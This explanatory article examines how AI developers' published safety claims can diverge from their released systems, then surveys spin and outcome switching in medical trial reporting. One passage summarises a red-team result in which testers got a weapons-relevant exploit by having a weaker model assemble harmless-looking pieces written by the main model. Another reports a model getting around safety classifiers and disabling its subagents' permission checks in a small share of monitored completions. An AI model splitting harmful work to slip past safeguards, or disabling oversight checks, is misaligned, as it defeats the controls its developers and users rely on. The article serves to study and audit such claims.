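# How AI developers' published safety claims diverge from what their released systems do

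## What a safety claim is and how it can be checked

A safety claim is a published statement that an AI system, a safeguard or a company process keeps a stated risk within bounds. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make these claims when they release new models. The claims range from narrow numerical results (a model refused 99% of a set of harmful requests) to broad judgments (the risk is low). Customers, insurers and policymakers mostly have to take them on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. That material rarely shows the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

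A released system can fall short of its developer's safety claim for many reasons, some of them mundane. A company may test one version and release another, word a conclusion more strongly than its data support, or change a promise after making it. Medical researchers have studied similar faults for decades. One is "spin", which means reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are, whatever the motive. Public registries of planned trials let researchers compare what a study promised to do with what it reported.

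### Where developers make their claims

The longest document is usually the system card (or model card), the report that a developer publishes with a new model. It gives test results, describes safeguards and draws a safety conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It concludes, among other things, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

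A safety framework is a standing document that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets out the company's plans alongside thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability.

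Behaviour rules describe how a model should act. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company applies them to teenagers. For example, OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with users known or predicted to be under 18.

Product announcements contain safety claims too, usually in a sentence or two. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and gives these as the reason it can offer the model to all users. The announcement doesn't explain what "strong" means, so readers have to look elsewhere, starting with the system card.

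### Four kinds of claim

Some claims place a capability below a threshold, as Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons does. To check such a claim, an outsider needs to know where the threshold is. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work on biological scenarios with the model's help, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet in one scenario, 13 of 16 participants stated that they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. When in doubt, OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model is over the threshold. It treats GPT‑5.3‑Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, while stating that it had no definitive evidence (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026).

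Other claims are about whether a safeguard works. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as refusal training, a filter or an age check. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and it counts as critical only if it is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks, on a model that adds a lot to what the attacker could already do. The claim therefore leaves open many less severe failures. An outside contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours attacking the safeguards and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got an exploit by adding a second, less capable model. In most of those sessions, the second model assembled the exploit from harmless-looking pieces that Fable had written. Anthropic expects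 weaker models could do about as well on their own. Whether the safeguards worked in those four sessions depends on whether the claim is about the model's own output or about what an attacker can achieve with it.

A developer may also claim that its model follows stated rules. These claims are often comparative. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a marginal safety claim and distinguishes it from the absolute claim that a system is acceptably safe for a given purpose. A marginal claim can be true even if both systems are unsafe.

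Finally, some claims are about process, such as that the company will run certain tests, watch for certain behaviour, or pause if things go wrong. These claims range from firm promises to hopes. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) presents safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as "an aspirational north star". A company can miss an aspiration without breaking its word, so what counts as a divergence depends on the exact wording.

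Claims about process are also hard to check from outside. Anyone with an account can test a model's refusals, but that access doesn't show whether OpenAI contains its models in sandboxed (isolated) environments during research, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI began giving four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, access to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. It describes the arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

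### Weights, snapshots and served systems

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training keeps changing them, so developers save fixed versions, called snapshots. Users interact with a served system, which combines a snapshot with written instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, hosting settings and routing, which decides which model answers a request. The snapshot behind a product name can change over time, sometimes through a silent update, which is a change to the served system that the developer does not disclose.

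Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells them as two products because Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, first through the API (the interface for software developers) with no system prompt, then on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a near-final version of the site's system prompt. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, so the system prompt cut failures by a factor of about eleven. Refusals of benign requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Neither test included the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

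A released system can therefore be safer than the model that was tested. OpenAI likewise ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers (automated filters) that it uses in production. But a business that builds its own product on the API writes its own instructions, so the claude.ai figure is not a reliable estimate of what that business's customers will get.

Some published results come from a system with fewer restrictions than the public one. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, and noted that its results reflected a special access level, "not the default production configuration". Testing this way is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user can get it to do. For this reason, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability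 Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers define which system their safety claim covers and where it will run. Without that definition, reviewers cannot tell whether the evidence applies to the system in use.

### Four questions and three possible findings

An outsider checking a safety claim can ask:

- Does the published evidence support the conclusion? This takes only the document and a careful reader.
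- Has the promise changed since the company made it? This takes the old versions. As GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, recounts, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The company released a substantially different version in February 2026, and its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.
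- Is the tested system the one served? This takes a record that links the result to a particular snapshot and its settings, and the record has to be recent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.
- Does an outside test reproduce the result? This takes access to the system and enough detail about the original test to repeat it.

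A claim that fails one of these checks may be unsupported, uncheckable or false, and each is a separate finding. A claim is unsupported if the published evidence, taken at face value, does not establish it, though it may still be true. A claim is uncheckable if outsiders cannot get the evidence that would settle it, and false if good evidence contradicts it as worded.

A safety claim that outsiders cannot check may still be true. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 0% for outside verification of its deployment measures, because the company said only that it "may" show unredacted versions of its publications to vetted testers or government agencies. The score reflects the lack of any promised check, and the measures could be good or bad.

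Engineers can sometimes make a safety claim checkable. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an AI agent and its safety filter inside a protected computing environment that signs a record of the code it executed. Users can then verify that the filter ran before they got their answer, but they can't be sure it worked, because a malicious developer could jailbreak it.

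A false claim does not prove deceit without evidence of what the company knew, since mistakes are common in long technical documents. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release, in part because some figures carried the wrong model's name. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. Both companies listed these changes in public changelogs.

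### A worked example: 99% against 90%

Suppose that a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful prompts and reports in the system card that it refused 990 of them, or 99%. Three months later an outsider tries 200 prompts on the public website and counts 180 refusals, or 90%. (The numbers are invented.)

If the true refusal rate were 99%, 200 prompts should produce about two failures, and getting 20 by chance would be close to impossible. A test of only ten prompts would be much weaker evidence. One failure would also give a measured rate of 90%, but a model with a true rate of 99% will fail at least once in ten prompts about 10% of the time.

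That leaves four main explanations, which a tester can separate by starting from the developer's original test and changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Run the outsider's prompts on the original snapshot and setup, with the developer's grader | Refusals fall to about 90% |
| Different version | Run the developer's prompts on the current served system, with the developer's grader | Refusals fall to about 90% |
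| Different grader | Have the outsider's grader mark the developer's stored answers again | Refusals fall to about 90% |
| Overstated claim | Repeat the original test exactly | Refusals come out well below 99% |

The causes can combine; for example, the grader might account for four points and the prompts for five. A claim can be overstated even if repeating the test exactly gives the same result. If the developer tested the model on 1,000 easy harmful requests and wrote that it "refuses 99% of harmful requests", the claim is too strong even though the number is right. Evidence of this would be in the prompts and in any records of harder tests that the company ran but did not report.

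Graders can score the same answer differently. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading, which the company calls deliberately conservative, flags answers like this for their procedural detail. A grader that checked only for a refusal might well have passed it. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its newest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The figures it prints for older models may also come from later versions of those models.

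Most of the checks in the table need something only the developer has, such as the original snapshot, the prompts or the stored answers. Without the developer's help, the outsider may have to conclude that the 99% can't be checked, even though the 90% seemed to show that it was false.

### How often, and out of what

A failure rate means little without its denominator, because the same system can have very different rates depending on what is counted. If an outside tester finds that a system fails on 10% of harmful prompts, that figure is a share of the prompts the tester chose. If one in 1,000 conversations on the site contains a request like these, the system fails in one conversation in 10,000. With ten million conversations a day, that is still 1,000 daily failures.

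Developers' own figures need the same care. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or permission controls, or switched off permission checks for its subagents, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (model outputs). That could mean a handful of incidents or many thousands, depending on how many completions Anthropic monitored.

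The number of attempts also matters. A system that resists 99% of single attacks will withstand 100 independent ones in a row only about 37% of the time. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts.

The same problem arises when someone asks how often developers' safety claims turn out to be wrong. Testers tend to look where they suspect a failure, which helps them find faults but overstates the general rate. Suppose a company has published 200 claims, and testers pick the 20 that users have complained about and find 12 of them false. That is 60% of the claims tested, but the share of all 200 that are false could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, because nobody has checked the other 180. To narrow that range, the testers would have to check some of the claims that nobody had complained about, ideally a random sample.

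## Spin in medical papers

Medical researchers have checked whole samples of papers, not just those that drew complaints, to estimate how often papers overstate their results. Most of this work concerns randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparator, such as an older drug. A trial should have a primary outcome, the main result it is designed to measure, such as the time until the disease gets worse in a cancer trial.

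Researchers are supposed to choose the primary outcome in advance, because a trial that measures many things will probably find a difference in one of them by luck. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial of such a treatment with 20 independent outcomes has about a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

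A trial has a null result if its primary outcome misses the 5% significance threshold. This doesn't prove that the treatment is useless, since a small trial can easily miss a real benefit. Hemming (2022) warns that authors reporting trials with non-significant findings almost always misinterpret the primary result.

### How coders find spin

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) defined spin as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" that present a treatment as beneficial despite a null primary outcome, or that distract the reader from the null result. Many later studies build on this definition. Because it doesn't depend on motive, coders can identify spin from the paper alone.

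Of 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006, 72 had a clearly identified primary outcome and a null result. Two readers used a standard form to compare each trial's result with how each section of the report presented it. They found spin in 18% of titles, 50% of main-text conclusions and 58% of conclusions in abstracts, the only part of a paper that many clinicians read.

Some coders also grade the severity of spin. A conclusion shows signs of "high" spin if it expresses no uncertainty, doesn't call for further trials, doesn't admit that the primary outcome was null, or recommends the treatment anyway. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, combined the studies that had used this scale and found high spin in the conclusions of about 30% of 474 abstracts and 22% of 346 main texts.

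### One null result, two conclusions

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a trial that compared two drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer, with the drugs masked as "treatment A" and "comparator B". The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The median was 5.4 months on A and 3.4 months on B. But the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression over the whole trial, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14 (p = 0.43). The data are therefore consistent with any effect from a 26% cut in the rate of progression on A to a 14% increase.

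The published abstract concludes that "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B". It also describes the results as slightly favouring A and presents A as a further option for patients. To show that one drug is at least as effective as another, researchers must decide beforehand how much worse it could be and still count as equal, then rule out a larger shortfall. The abstract gives no such limit. The only significant advantage it reports for A is longer-lasting responses, a secondary outcome. The share of patients who responded was 17.5% on both drugs.

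For an experiment on readers, Boutron and other colleagues rewrote the conclusion as "Treatment A was not more effective than comparator B". They also added results missing from the original abstract, including the share of patients who had died (35.4% on A and 33.5% on B). The rewritten conclusion is still slightly too strong, because the confidence interval includes a moderate benefit. A more accurate conclusion would be that the trial did not show that A delays progression longer than B, and that its results are compatible with either a moderate benefit or a small harm.

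### How common it is, and what forms it takes

Chiu, Grundy and Bero gathered 35 reports that measured spin in biomedical papers. For superiority trials (those designed to show that one treatment beats another) with null primary outcomes, a median of 60.5% of abstracts contained spin, based on five measurements ranging from 40.0% to 68.1%. The median for main texts was 60.3%, also based on five measurements.

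These shares cover only null trials. For superiority trials in general, the median share with spin was 16.3% for abstracts (from only two measurements) and 34.5% for main texts. Authors presumably have less need for spin when their primary outcome is favorable.

The most common practice, found in several of the reports on null trials, was to call two treatments equally good when the trial had tested whether one was better. Authors also recommend treatments on weak evidence. In a sample of observational studies, which follow patients without assigning treatments, 56% made a recommendation for clinical practice, and 86% of those didn't say that a randomised trial should come first.

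Other authors leave non-significant results out of the abstract. Of 43 papers on wound care, 32 gave at least one such result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract. A careful reader can catch this by reading the full paper, whereas outcome switching can leave no trace in the paper.

Spin also occurs in presentation, as when an abstract is overoptimistic, a non-significant result is called a "trend", or side effects go unmentioned. Nine out of ten papers on implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, did not discuss complications. Outsiders can rarely tell whether authors meant to mislead, but in one case researchers had internal company documents. In an email about a Pfizer comparison, with the subject line "spinning Serpell" (Serpell was the study's lead investigator), the sender asked how to make it "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

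The evidence on whether industry funding leads to more spin is inconclusive. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found spin 8% more often in industry-funded ones, with a confidence interval from 13% less often to 34% more often. They rightly call the results inconclusive in their abstract, but in their results section they write that industry studies were "no more likely" to have spin. This is much the same mistake as calling two drugs equally good because a trial found no significant difference between them.

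### Why the definition moves the rate

The highest recent figure for spin comes from Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*. They checked the abstracts of 160 randomised trials against seven items, any one of which counted as spin. In 90% of the trials, the abstract didn't mention adverse events, such as falls or skin irritation. In 77%, it presented a non-significant primary outcome too favourably, mainly by relying on improvement within the robot group. Patients often recover somewhat without a robot, so the robot group's improvement should be compared with the other group's.

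Omitting adverse events from an abstract would not count as spin under the 2010 definition. Even without that item, at least 81% of the abstracts would still have spin, because about 130 of the 160 had two or more kinds.

The coders also pushed the rate up by treating every outcome as primary when a trial didn't name a primary outcome, as more than a quarter didn't. Some trials had more than 15 outcomes, so a few were likely to be non-significant, and an abstract has little room to report them all. Tier and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too strict.

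Definitions have moved the figures in other fields too:

- For tinnitus, *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found "actual" spin in 75% of trials and "potential" spin in 85%.
- Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, found spin in 84% of abstracts. The most common kind, in 53%, was causal language such as "increases", which can be perfectly proper in a randomised trial.
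- Cruz, Braga and colleagues (2024), in *Spin in dental publications*, found 13 studies with rates from 30% to 86%. Those that looked at randomised trials had used a variety of classification schemes.

So the gap between 97% and 60% is not evidence that physiotherapy researchers are less honest than others.

### What spin does to readers

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested the effect with a randomised trial of their own. They took abstracts of null cancer trials that contained spin, wrote a second version of each without it, and gave 300 clinicians one abstract each. Those who got spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. They also thought the trial less rigorous, yet were more interested in reading the full paper. (Tier and colleagues,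 citing this trial, get the finding on rigour backwards.)

In a larger trial, *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, 622 primary care physicians in Japan read abstracts with or without overstated conclusions, and their ratings of benefit differed by only 0.07 points. The abstracts reported the primary outcome clearly, so the physicians could see the actual result. Spin may do most of its harm when that result is hard to find. *The influence of the statistical significance of results and spin* (Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke, 2022) found that spin swayed readers of a hypothetical trial when its result was non-significant, but apparently not when it was significant.

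Patients and carers seem easier to sway than doctors. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (2019), Boutron and colleagues had patients and carers read news stories about drug studies. Readers of stories about late-stage randomised trials rated the drug's benefit at 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. In the two experiments on early-stage research, spin raised the ratings by 1.7 and 1.8 points. All of these experiments measured opinions, and a higher rating doesn't necessarily lead a doctor to prescribe the drug or a patient to take it.

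Many people now use language models to search and summarise medical papers. Yun, Zhang and colleagues gave 22 models the cancer abstracts from the 2014 trial, with and without spin, and asked the same question about benefit. The models' ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians, and spin swayed every model more than it had swayed the clinicians. Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment cut the average difference to 1.14. In a second test, on 150 abstracts from other fields, the difference without that step was 1.99. GPT-4o wrote the spin-free versions for that test, and it may have removed less of the spin than the human editors had from the cancer abstracts. The models tested included GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are all long out of date, so the figures may not hold for current models.

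### Is spin in the eye of the coder?

One reader may see spin where another sees fair optimism, so most research teams have at least two people code each paper independently and then settle their differences. Teams did this in 27 of the 34 reports in Chiu and colleagues' review that had coded papers. They hid the author, funder or journal from the coders in only two reports, so prior opinions about a drug company, for example, could have affected the coding in the rest.

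Researchers usually report agreement between coders as kappa, which is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether spin was present. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* reports an average kappa of 0.56.

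In trials of robotic physiotherapy, agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.78 on whether the abstract mentioned adverse events, but only 0.35 on whether it was too enthusiastic. It fell to 0.10 on whether a primary result favouring the comparator had been left out. This last figure overstates the disagreement, because only six trials had such a result. The coders gave matching answers for 92.5% of trials, though they would have matched nearly as often by chance. Agreement was poor on most items even though Tier and colleagues had first expanded the definitions and practised on other trials.

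People who check papers for spin disagree mostly about wording. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, had two people judge independently whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. They agreed on 243, and the other seven disagreements were due to simple mistakes. In the robotics study, the coders agreed on whether an abstract showed excessive enthusiasm in only 72.5% of cases.

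This is a good reason to distrust an exact rate of spin or a small difference between two fields, but a much weaker reason to doubt that spin is common. Some spin takes little judgment to spot. In the 2010 study, every trial had a null result, yet the conclusions in 17 of the 72 abstracts dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness.

### Automatic detection

Yun, Zhang and colleagues also asked their 22 models whether each cancer abstract contained spin. Average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 97%. Yet even the models that were good at spotting spin rated treatments higher when the abstract contained it.

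Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues looked for spin less directly, by asking a model whether a trial had met its primary outcome, first from the conclusion alone and then from the title and full abstract. If the answer changed from yes to no, the conclusion might contain spin. With OpenAI's o1, this method flagged 10 of 104 trials that had missed their primary outcome. Six of the conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome, one pointed to an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them. The other two were false alarms, apparently because o1 mistook the comparator for the new treatment.

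Nobody coded all 104 trials for spin, so the number of trials with spin that o1 missed is unknown. Koechli and colleagues randomly checked ten trials that o1 had classified correctly from the conclusion alone. In one of them, the conclusion gave the primary outcome only for a subgroup that had done well.

Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, worked on a narrower task that would help to catch outcome switching. Their system decides whether an outcome reported in a paper matches the trial's primary outcome. This can take medical knowledge, such as knowing that "glycaemic control" matches HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. Three small open models, voting together, were right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right on about 79%. The system found 79% of the true matches, and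 about a quarter of the matches it reported were wrong. A person or another program must also extract the outcomes from the paper first.

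## Outcome switching and the trial registries that exposed it

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those specified before a trial began, without disclosing the change. Suppose researchers plan to judge a heart drug by deaths within a year, find no difference, and publish a paper that presents days in hospital as the primary outcome. Every number in the paper could be correct, so readers could detect the switch only from an earlier record of the plan.

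### How switching inflates results

If a treatment has no effect, a trial with 20 independent outcomes has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The chance of at least one that favours the treatment over the comparator is about 40% (1 − 0.975^20). If the researchers present that outcome as their primary one, readers will assume that the risk of such a false positive was only 2.5%.

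Picking the best-looking outcome also exaggerates the size of the effect. Chance moves every estimate away from the true value, typically by about one standard error. The most favourable of 20 independent estimates overshoots by nearly two standard errors on average.

Outcomes in a real trial tend to move together, which lowers these figures. But researchers can often define a single outcome in several ways. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the treatment made no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis showed that the choice of definition could have decided the result, but not that the original researchers had picked a convenient one.

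### How registries came about

Trial registries let outsiders see the original plan. ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest, opened in 2000 and began accepting summary results in 2008, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

In 2005 the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors stopped considering trials for publication unless the researchers had registered them. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) calls this requirement the key driver of registration.

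The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires researchers to register many trials of drugs and medical devices within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post summary results within a year of the primary completion date, which is when they collect the last data on the primary outcome. The detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017. Most of the about 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov in July 2024 fell outside the law, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. The law exempts observational studies, behavioural research and the earliest (phase 1) drug trials.

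A registry entry lists a trial's sponsor, treatments, start and completion dates, and planned primary and secondary outcomes. Researchers can edit the entry, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the dated earlier versions. Without them, a team could rewrite its plan to match its paper, and a reader comparing the two would not see the change.

Anyone checking for a switch has to decide which version of a trial's outcomes counts as the plan. Goldacre and colleagues used the last version dated before the trial began. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022) generally used the outcome that ClinicalTrials.gov labels "original". Neither method works well if the researchers registered late, as they did in 49 of the 101 trials that Pellat and colleagues examined, because a team that changed its outcomes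 before registering would leave no trace in the registry.

### How often researchers switch

The most widely cited estimate comes from a 2015 review by Jones, Keil and colleagues, who gathered 27 studies that compared planned outcomes with published ones. The median share of trials with a discrepancy in the primary outcome was 31% (interquartile range 17% to 45%). A larger 2023 analysis of 89 articles, summarised by Prieto and colleagues, put the share at about a third. Wider registration has made switching easier to find, but these figures show little sign that it has become much rarer.

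Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, found a higher rate in drug trials for COVID-19. In 104 of 212 trials (49%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Some researchers kept the outcome but changed the time point, for example by reporting patients' condition on day 15 instead of day 7. In 39 trials, researchers replaced the primary outcome completely. Many of these changes may have been sensible, because doctors were still learning about a new disease, but only 16 of the 104 reports justified the change, even though Kapp and colleagues counted any acknowledgement of it as a justification. Among the colorectal cancer trials, 23 of 101 had switched outcomes, and none of the papers mentioned it.

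As with spin, the measured rate of selective reporting depends heavily on how it is defined. Prieto and colleagues cite two studies of stroke trials. One counted changes to any outcome and found selective reporting in 72 of 82 trials (88%). In the other, Syed and colleagues (2023) looked for bias in the primary outcome alone and judged the risk to be high in 6 of 123 trials (5%). They had started with 600 trials but could find no registry entry or protocol (the detailed plan for a trial) for the other 477. The 5% therefore applies only to trials with one of these records, which may also be the better-run ones.

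Authors can be careless or have good reasons to change a plan, so a discrepancy doesn't prove bias. But if they switch outcomes to get a better result, the changes should tend to favour statistical significance. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that 19 of the 23 changes they could assess did. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found the same tendency in 15 of 25 acupuncture trials with discrepancies, but in only 6 of 16 of the colorectal trials. These counts suggest that some researchers switch outcomes to get a better result, but they don't identify which ones.

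Commercial funding doesn't seem to be the main cause of outcome switching. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found switching in 39 of 216 cancer drug trials (18%), about half of it minor. The rate was 10% in trials with for-profit funding and 22% in those with non-profit funding. Companies may plan their trials more carefully. They may also leave more of their unfavourable trials unpublished, which would leave no paper to check.

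### COMPare: 67 trials in six weeks

Most studies of outcome switching give an overall rate, years after the papers came out. Goldacre and colleagues instead tried to correct individual papers as journals published them. Their project, COMPare, covered every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that asks authors to report every planned outcome and explain any changes made after the trial began.

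For each of the 67 trials, one researcher collected the paper, its appendices, the registry entry and any public protocol. The researcher looked first for a protocol written before the trial started, or a later one with a log of changes that revealed the original outcomes. If neither existed, the researcher used the registry entry. The researcher then searched the paper and appendices for each planned outcome and noted whether it was missing or had moved between primary and secondary. The researcher also recorded new outcomes that the trial's authors had not identified as new. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated the data extraction with them. Each trial took one to seven hours to assess.

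The team found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 trials (87%). Leaving out one planned secondary outcome was enough to count, and the trials had an average of 12 each, so the 87% is not the share that switched their main result. In 13 trials (19%), authors did not report a planned primary outcome anywhere. Across all the trials, authors correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

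If a paper declared a change, COMPare counted the outcome as correctly reported, without judging the reason for the change. Researchers may have to change a plan because a measurement proves unworkable or because other trials have made it obsolete. Penalising every change would have treated those cases the same as concealed ones, and judging the reasons would have drawn the team into medical arguments about 67 different trials. The 87% therefore measures only undisclosed changes. A declared change can still be a response to disappointing data, but readers who know about it can at least be more cautious.

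The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of the 20 it received, after an average delay of 150 days, though it gives readers only two weeks to submit a letter. The *BMJ* and *Annals* put all seven of theirs online. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. Only one of the 58 trials, published in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction about its outcomes.

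### The editors' objections

The editors of *Annals* objected that no trial is perfectly designed at the outset and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them, and that they had applied the same rule in their coding. Authors of the *Annals* trials had declared only 6% of the outcomes they added.

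*NEJM* and *JAMA* said they didn't have space to report every outcome. COMPare replied that authors had found room for an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. That reply is less convincing for *NEJM*, where authors added 63 outcomes but left out 214 of the 404 planned secondary ones. A better reply is that COMPare also searched the online appendices, where space is not a problem.

NEJM also argued that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry entry and protocol. Few readers will spend hours doing that for a single paper, and those who tried would have found a public pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials. NEJM said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was listed as an endorsing journal.

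Several editors considered the registries unreliable. *Annals* said entries were often outdated or vague and preferred to use protocols, while *JAMA* regarded errors in an entry as mainly a matter for the people running the registry. Researchers do neglect their entries. For one trial, COMPare found three conflicting sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. But readers also need to know if the public plan is wrong, and *Annals* could not point them to a better one, because none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial.

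Some critics disputed COMPare's accuracy. NEJM gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one case, they said, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. COMPare was defending its own work, but it had published its coding sheets, so anyone could check them. After months of scrutiny by editors and authors who had reason to look for mistakes, the team acknowledged two coding errors among 756 discrepancies.

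Authors also objected. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare* (2019), the team analysed replies from 20 groups of researchers and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. One group complained that COMPare counted each date of measurement as a separate outcome, which had given their trial 21 undeclared outcomes. CONSORT does count them separately, and rightly, since authors could otherwise report only the most flattering date. Still, counting this way makes the total of 365 new outcomes look more dramatic than it is, though it has less effect on the number of trials with a discrepancy.

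### Published papers against the regulator's files

A drug regulator's files can serve the same purpose as a registry. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the plans and results of its trials, including the unfavourable ones. The agency's reviewers judge each trial by the outcome the company originally chose.

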